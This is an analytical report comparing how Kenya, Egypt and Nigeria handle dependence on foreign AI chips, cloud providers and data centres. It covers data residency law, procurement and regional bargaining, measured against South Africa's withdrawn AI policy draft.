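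Nigeria published its AI strategy for 2025 to 2029 on 19 September 2025 as a "living document", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. Its formal status is somewhat unclear, because Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported six months later that the National Assembly had yet to give final approval. Buza and Taha (2026) found in August that Nigeria had no standalone AI law, though legislators were considering several proposals. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* mentions a 2025 bill called the Nigeria Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill.

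Nigeria's most important document on foreign dependence is probably its National Digital Cloud Policy of 17 August 2026, which replaced a 2019 policy. According to Templars' *Nigeria’s National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), it took effect immediately, except for the part on sovereignty. Nigeria can therefore already offer incentives to cloud investors, but the rules on what those investors must keep in the country will not take effect until the president acts.

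### How each government describes the dependence

The Government of Kenya was the most explicit about this dependence. On page 60 it warned that the supply of AI chips is "often dominated by a few key players in developed economies", and that Kenya could lose access through export controls, high costs or shortages. In a separate entry, it warned that relying on data centres abroad could compromise data sovereignty. South Africa's draft combined these two problems in a single bullet.

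Kenya's strategy doesn't say which countries it means by "developed economies". It mentions the United States and China as rivals over chips, but not as Kenya's suppliers. The term suggests the United States and perhaps Taiwan, and almost by definition excludes China. This omission is strange because Huawei built the national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi, under a 2019 contract funded by a Chinese loan. The strategy mentions the data centre but not Huawei's role in building it.

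Egypt's list of threats to its AI ambitions included researchers leaving the country, job losses and reduced access to data, but not foreign suppliers. Egypt did want to change "from a data consumer to a producer and developer of data", and it hoped that a domestic fibre-optic industry would contribute to "technological self-reliance".

In arguing for buying more computers, Egypt cites a white paper from Inspur, a Chinese company that makes and sells servers, for the claim that one extra point on a computing index raises GDP by 1.8%. This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since rich countries can afford more computers. The same research covered South Africa, so it may also be the source of the "national computing power index" that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies left undefined in its draft.

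Nigerian officials describe foreign infrastructure mainly as an opportunity. The *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026), from the state IT development agency NITDA, presents Nigeria as West Africa's preferred destination for hyperscale data centres and "sovereign compute". It projects that the cloud market will grow from $1.03 billion in 2025 to $3.28 billion within five years. If most of that money goes to Amazon and Microsoft, Nigeria will have far more cloud computing but will also depend more on the United States.

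Foreign suppliers also helped with Nigeria's AI strategy. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists 151 contributors, of whom 22 worked for Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon or Huawei. Huawei had seven, more than any of the American companies. Like the comments that Microsoft and Huawei sent on South Africa's framework, this shows that the companies had access, but not that they influenced the result. Kenya's government thanked Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain for supporting its strategy.

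### Where a hospital can keep its X-rays

Suppose that hospitals in Nairobi, Cairo and Abuja each want to store their chest X-rays in Ireland, as the Johannesburg hospital might.

The Nairobi hospital would have the most trouble. Kenya's 2021 regulations under its Data Protection Act cover several kinds of data of strategic interest to the state, including elections, basic education, and primary and secondary health care. Anyone processing such data has to use a server in Kenya and keep a copy there. Kenya's AI strategy promises to "enhance data residency requirements" further and to classify data collected from Kenyans. It uses the share of local data "meeting the standards of sovereignty" as a measure of progress, but the table that contains this target doesn't define the standards.

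Egypt's 2020 data protection law prohibits sending personal data abroad unless the destination protects it as well as Egypt does and the sender has a licence or permit from the data protection authority. This is stricter than South Africa's POPIA, which normally lets a company judge for itself whether a transfer is lawful. But the Egyptian law had little effect for years, because the government didn't issue the detailed regulations until late 2025 and was still setting up the authority when it published its AI strategy. The strategy also includes a national data centre that would "lessen cross-border data transmission".

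In Nigeria, whether a hospital can store patient records abroad may depend on who owns the hospital. The 2023 data protection law allows transfers abroad on roughly the same grounds as South Africa's law, but older guidelines from the IT agency require government data to stay in Nigeria, which might include a public hospital's records. American trade officials have complained about those guidelines for years, although Nigeria has enforced them unevenly. The new cloud policy's residency rule, once approved, would cover only "sovereign data".

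Kenya and Egypt already have stricter binding rules than South Africa on where data is kept. These rules keep more data inside each country, but an American court could still order an American company to hand over an X-ray stored in its Nairobi data centre.

### Plans for domestic computing

Kenya has the most ambitious plans. The government wants three AI-capable data centres and a national factory for AI chips by 2030, to "reduce reliance on foreign technology providers". The data centres are feasible. They would have to meet TIA-942, an American standard that covers power, cooling and reliability, but not who owns a data centre or makes its processors.

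The chip factory is not realistic. TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the Kenyan plan at about $1.2 billion, so one such factory would cost about eighteen times as much. The government also chose a weak measure of success, the number of semiconductors manufactured. A small plant could make millions of simple sensors without reducing Kenya's need for Nvidia's processors.

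Egypt started with a computer that had 68 graphics processors, which is useful for university research. Cassava's first phase in South Africa has about 3,000. To expand, the government planned to survey Egyptian industries about their computing needs, write a five-year forecast, and build a national data centre with more processors. It would then assess its hardware needs every year, negotiate with at least two manufacturers, and sign long-term contracts.

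That last step is more useful than anything about hardware in South Africa's draft, because an official can carry it out and an auditor can check it, even though Egypt's document never cites dependence as a concern. But Nvidia and AMD would count as two manufacturers, and a single American export rule could stop both. Egypt would be safer with one American and one Chinese supplier, although its engineers would have to maintain software for both kinds of chip. Long-term contracts would protect it from rising prices but make it harder to switch suppliers. The action table for the data centre doesn't include a budget.

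Nigeria's reported results are mainly in research and language models. NCAIR's *Two Years of Nigeria’s National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ₦12 billion for research clusters, six home-grown language models and more than 6,000 hours of recorded speech. The ₦12 billion is less than $10 million, and only part of it is likely to be spent on processors.

Calling a model "home-grown" can also be misleading. In September 2025 the Nigerian government released N-ATLaS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English that is adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama 3. Building on Llama was sensible, because Meta can't withdraw the copy and training a model from scratch would have cost far more. N-ATLaS is a working example of the locally controlled open model that Adams recommends for South Africa. But Nigerian developers will depend on Meta or another foreign company if they want a better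 base model.

### What the governments ask of foreign companies

Kenya's strategy calls for partnership agreements with other countries and global technology companies to transfer knowledge and develop infrastructure, with a target of two public-private projects in five years. No rule requires the companies to share knowledge. In The Standard's report, a speaker named Michie urged the government to insist on local capability, local control where needed, and benefits for the local economy, but the strategy makes none of these a condition.

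Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said in November that dependence on foreign platforms and a shortage of technical skills weakened the country's position in negotiations, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Asked whether Kenya had enough control over data held by foreign companies, she answered, "It's a yes and no". Her view deserves some weight because she had spent years regulating these companies.

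Egypt's strategy includes a "hyperscaler partnership program", under which officials would negotiate with cloud companies, propose models for working together and sign agreements. The strategy sets no minimum terms for those agreements, but it would require both foreign and Egyptian companies to tell users how they process data and to disclose regularly how they analyse and distribute it. South Africa's draft had nothing as specific.

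Nigeria now requires federal bodies to consider cloud services first when they buy computing, and to buy through Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned company, according to Templars. Because it buys for so many agencies, Galaxy Backbone could negotiate for customer-held encryption keys or exit terms that no single agency could get. If it doesn't, a pooled contract could spread bad terms to more agencies.

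South Africa has moved in the opposite direction by letting departments bypass SITA, its central buyer, when it is too slow or expensive. Nigeria's scheme could become slow or expensive too. Either country might do better if a central agency negotiated standard terms and each department placed its own orders.

Enforcement is weak in all three countries. Nigeria's communications ministry leads its AI strategy and the IT agency helps to implement it, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). But the agency is also trying to attract the companies it would have to discipline. Egypt's National Council for AI oversees its strategy. Kenya's Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI in July, according to *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026). That gives ministers a body to hold responsible for missed targets, and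 South Africa's draft did not provide one for hardware. Kenya's AI bill proposed a commissioner who could have audited companies, but analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* thought the bill had gaps on data sovereignty.

### Who supplies the infrastructure

The best-known project is in Kenya, where Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre in May 2024. G42 would build it at Olkaria, a site of geothermal power stations, and Microsoft's cloud would run on it. The companies planned to start with 100 MW within two years of signing final agreements and eventually reach one gigawatt. One gigawatt is more than 40% of Kenya's peak electricity demand, so the full version would need many new power stations.

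Neither Microsoft nor the Emirati company G42 appears to have announced the opening of their planned data centre in Kenya. Kenya's strategy mentions plans for "a state-of-the-art green data centre" without naming either company. If they build it, Kenya will have a large data centre but little say over its equipment, and will depend on G42 as the owner, Microsoft for cloud services and American chips. The US government has influence over all three, including G42, which agreed to phase out Chinese equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

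Smaller Kenyan projects may do more for sovereignty. Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* reports the launch of what its backers call the country's first sovereign cloud. Customers of any sovereign cloud should ask who owns it, who holds the encryption keys and whose software it needs.

In Egypt, Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo in May 2024 and presented an Arabic language model at the launch. The region is running, and some of the new African data centres that Huawei counted in 2025 are there. An Egyptian ministry could keep all its files in Cairo, as the strategy calls for, and still depend on one Chinese company for its cloud, servers and perhaps its language model.

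Galaxy Backbone itself relies on Huawei, a Chinese supplier. In 2018 it signed a contract with Huawei to extend Nigeria's national fibre network, with a $328 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of China. The project included a data centre in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Nigeria's federal agencies will therefore buy cloud services through a Nigerian company that uses a lot of Huawei equipment. MTN, a South African company, is another of Nigeria's foreign suppliers. It opened a data centre in Lagos in July 2025 and charges for its cloud services in naira, much as BCX bills in rand.

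### Do the texts resemble South Africa's?

| | South Africa's withdrawn draft | Kenya | Egypt | Nigeria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | Redraft under way | Strategy final, policy in draft, bill close to failing | Strategy final | Strategy published, cloud policy mostly in force |
| Foreign dependence | US and Chinese hardware | Foreign chips and data centres, no suppliers named | Not among the listed threats | Foreign investment as an opportunity |
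| Data location | Sovereignty as an aim, no rule | Stricter residency on top of the 2021 rules | Fewer transfers abroad, on top of the licence rule | Residency for "sovereign data", if the president approves |
| Domestic computing | National data centres and AI factories, no dates or budget | Three data centres and a chip factory within five years | National data centre, at least two hardware makers | Investor incentives, ₦12 billion for research clusters |
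| Foreign companies | Accountability standards, not yet written | Partnerships and knowledge transfer | Partnerships and disclosure of data use | Incentives, federal purchases through one buyer |
| Responsible body | None for hardware | Cabinet committee, data commissioner | National Council for AI, data protection authority | Communications ministry, IT agency, Galaxy Backbone |

The most direct comparison between these countries is in Williams (2026), *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*. He wrote in December that those three had published plans while South Africa "remains at framework stage". He is right about which countries had published plans, but he compares their progress and risks such as biased decisions and cyberattacks, not their dependence on the United States and China. Adams made claims about the whole continent but didn't discuss any Nigerian, Egyptian or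 Kenyan document. Buza and Taha compared Nigeria with eight other African jurisdictions, but also on AI governance in general.

South Africa's text on dependence resembles Kenya's more than Nigeria's or Egypt's. Kenya's drafters wrote of "data colonialism", while South Africa's wanted to prevent "colonial-era data extraction practices". Both planned local data centres alongside partnerships with foreign companies, and neither set minimum terms. The International Science Council (2026) describes Kenya's aim as moving from consumer to net exporter of AI, which is close to what Rosman wants for South Africa. However, only South Africa's drafters named the United States and China as the countries theirs depended on, and they did so in one sentence.

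Williams's contrast also makes the published plans look more advanced than they are. Kenyan officials have a list of projects with deadlines, which is an advantage over South African officials, who have a two-bullet section on infrastructure from 2024. But one of the Kenyan projects is a chip factory that the country almost certainly won't build by 2030, and South Africa already has more data-centre capacity than the other countries in the comparison, though it has no plan.

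### Has South Africa set the terms for the continent?

Adams argued that the terms South Africa accepts from AI infrastructure companies will set the precedent for the region, and that weaker countries would struggle to get anything South Africa hadn't insisted on. If Microsoft and Huawei expanded on ordinary commercial terms, he wrote, "extractive" infrastructure would become normal across Africa for a decade.

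Other African countries have already applied their laws to foreign technology companies. Kenya's courts have ruled that Meta can be sued there, first in cases that content moderators brought over their working conditions and dismissal, and in April 2025 in a case over posts that allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia. In May 2025 a Kenyan judge ordered Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, to delete the iris scans it had collected from Kenyans. In South Africa, Meta and Google are still arguing with the Information Regulator over whether the country's law applies to them.

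Nigeria has imposed a much larger penalty than South Africa's data protection law, POPIA, allows. In April 2025 a tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for violating Nigerians' consumer and privacy rights. The largest fine under POPIA is R10 million, or about $600,000. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but both are still available there. A threat to leave a country of more than 230 million people isn't very credible, even if most of them spend little online.

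Nigeria's earlier dispute with Twitter shows the harm such pressure can do. The government blocked the service in June 2021 after it deleted a post by the president. It lifted the block seven months later, saying that Twitter had agreed to register a Nigerian company, appoint a local representative and pay tax. Those concessions were real, but Nigerians had lost a major means of communication in the meantime, and a West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful. South Africa shouldn't use the same method to get better cloud contracts.

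Egypt controls a bottleneck that is more useful as leverage than South Africa's platinum. Nearly all the undersea cables between Europe and Asia cross its territory, and Telecom Egypt, which is mostly state-owned, charges for the crossing. Google and Meta are among the companies that need the route, so Egypt can put pressure on the kind of firms it depends on. Google responded by planning a cable system through Israel and Jordan. Egypt has earned money from the cables, but it doesn't appear to have used its position to win better cloud terms.

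Adams wants data sovereignty guarantees and technology transfer to be requirements for building a large data centre, which none of these cases quite matches. His claim could still prove right for such requirements, because no one seems to have won them yet. Microsoft and G42 offered Kenya an innovation lab and skills training at Olkaria, but the companies proposed these themselves. If South Africa won binding terms, Kenya could ask for the same.

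The evidence also doesn't support his view that weaker countries have to follow the strongest. Kenya adopted its local storage rules more than two years before Microsoft and G42 announced their data centre plans, so the rules didn't stop them from making an offer. This evidence is weak because the data centre hasn't opened and local storage rules create business for local data centres. Still, South Africa could learn at least as much from its neighbours as they could from it, particularly from Kenya's courts and Nigeria's pooled purchasing.

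### The African Union and joint bargaining

African governments could try to bargain together. The African Union's Executive Council adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, after Egypt chaired the working group assigned to draft it. The strategy encourages members to write national plans, cooperate on data and computing infrastructure, and attract investment between 2025 and 2030. It isn't binding, and it doesn't create a body that could buy processors or negotiate with Microsoft on members' behalf.

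Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya* argues that sharing assets and aligning policies with neighbouring countries would reduce dependence on foreign firms and strengthen Africa's negotiating position. The benefit would depend on what the countries pool. South Africa accounts for about 70% of Africa's data-centre investment, so adding every other country's investment would increase South Africa's total by less than half. The combined total would still be under 1% of what the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026.

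South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya would have more bargaining power if they all gave customers the same right to change cloud providers. Together they have about 475 million people, slightly more than the European Union, so a company could hardly respond by leaving all four. But their combined economies are worth roughly $1.2 trillion a year, about 6% of the EU's, so they couldn't expect the same concessions as the EU.

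In March 2021 the African Union's vaccine programme ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine for its members, many of which could not have secured a good contract alone. Vaccines are easier to buy jointly than computing because every country wants the same product and can store its own share. A shared supercomputer has to be in one country, under that country's law and on its power grid. Dozens of African governments backed a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, but paying into it and agreeing where it should build are much harder than endorsing it.

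A digital trade protocol that African Union leaders adopted in 2024 could make it easier for countries to share computing facilities. Once in force, it would generally stop members from requiring each other's companies to use local facilities, except for legitimate public policy reasons. A Kenyan company could then serve South African customers from Nairobi more easily. Kenya's storage rules for health and education data might need an exception.

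The biggest obstacle is that these governments want the same investment. Kenya wants to be "Africa's leading artificial intelligence (AI) hub", Egypt wants to lead in Africa and the Arab region, and Nigeria is advertising itself as West Africa's preferred destination. South Africa's Treasury wants the country to be a regional hub too. A hyperscaler that dislikes one government's conditions can ask another for a better offer, and Nigeria's new incentives and the tax breaks under discussion in South Africa suggest it would get one. A short list of terms that all four refuse to waive, such as exit rights for public customers, would protect them better than a joint strategy with no conditions.
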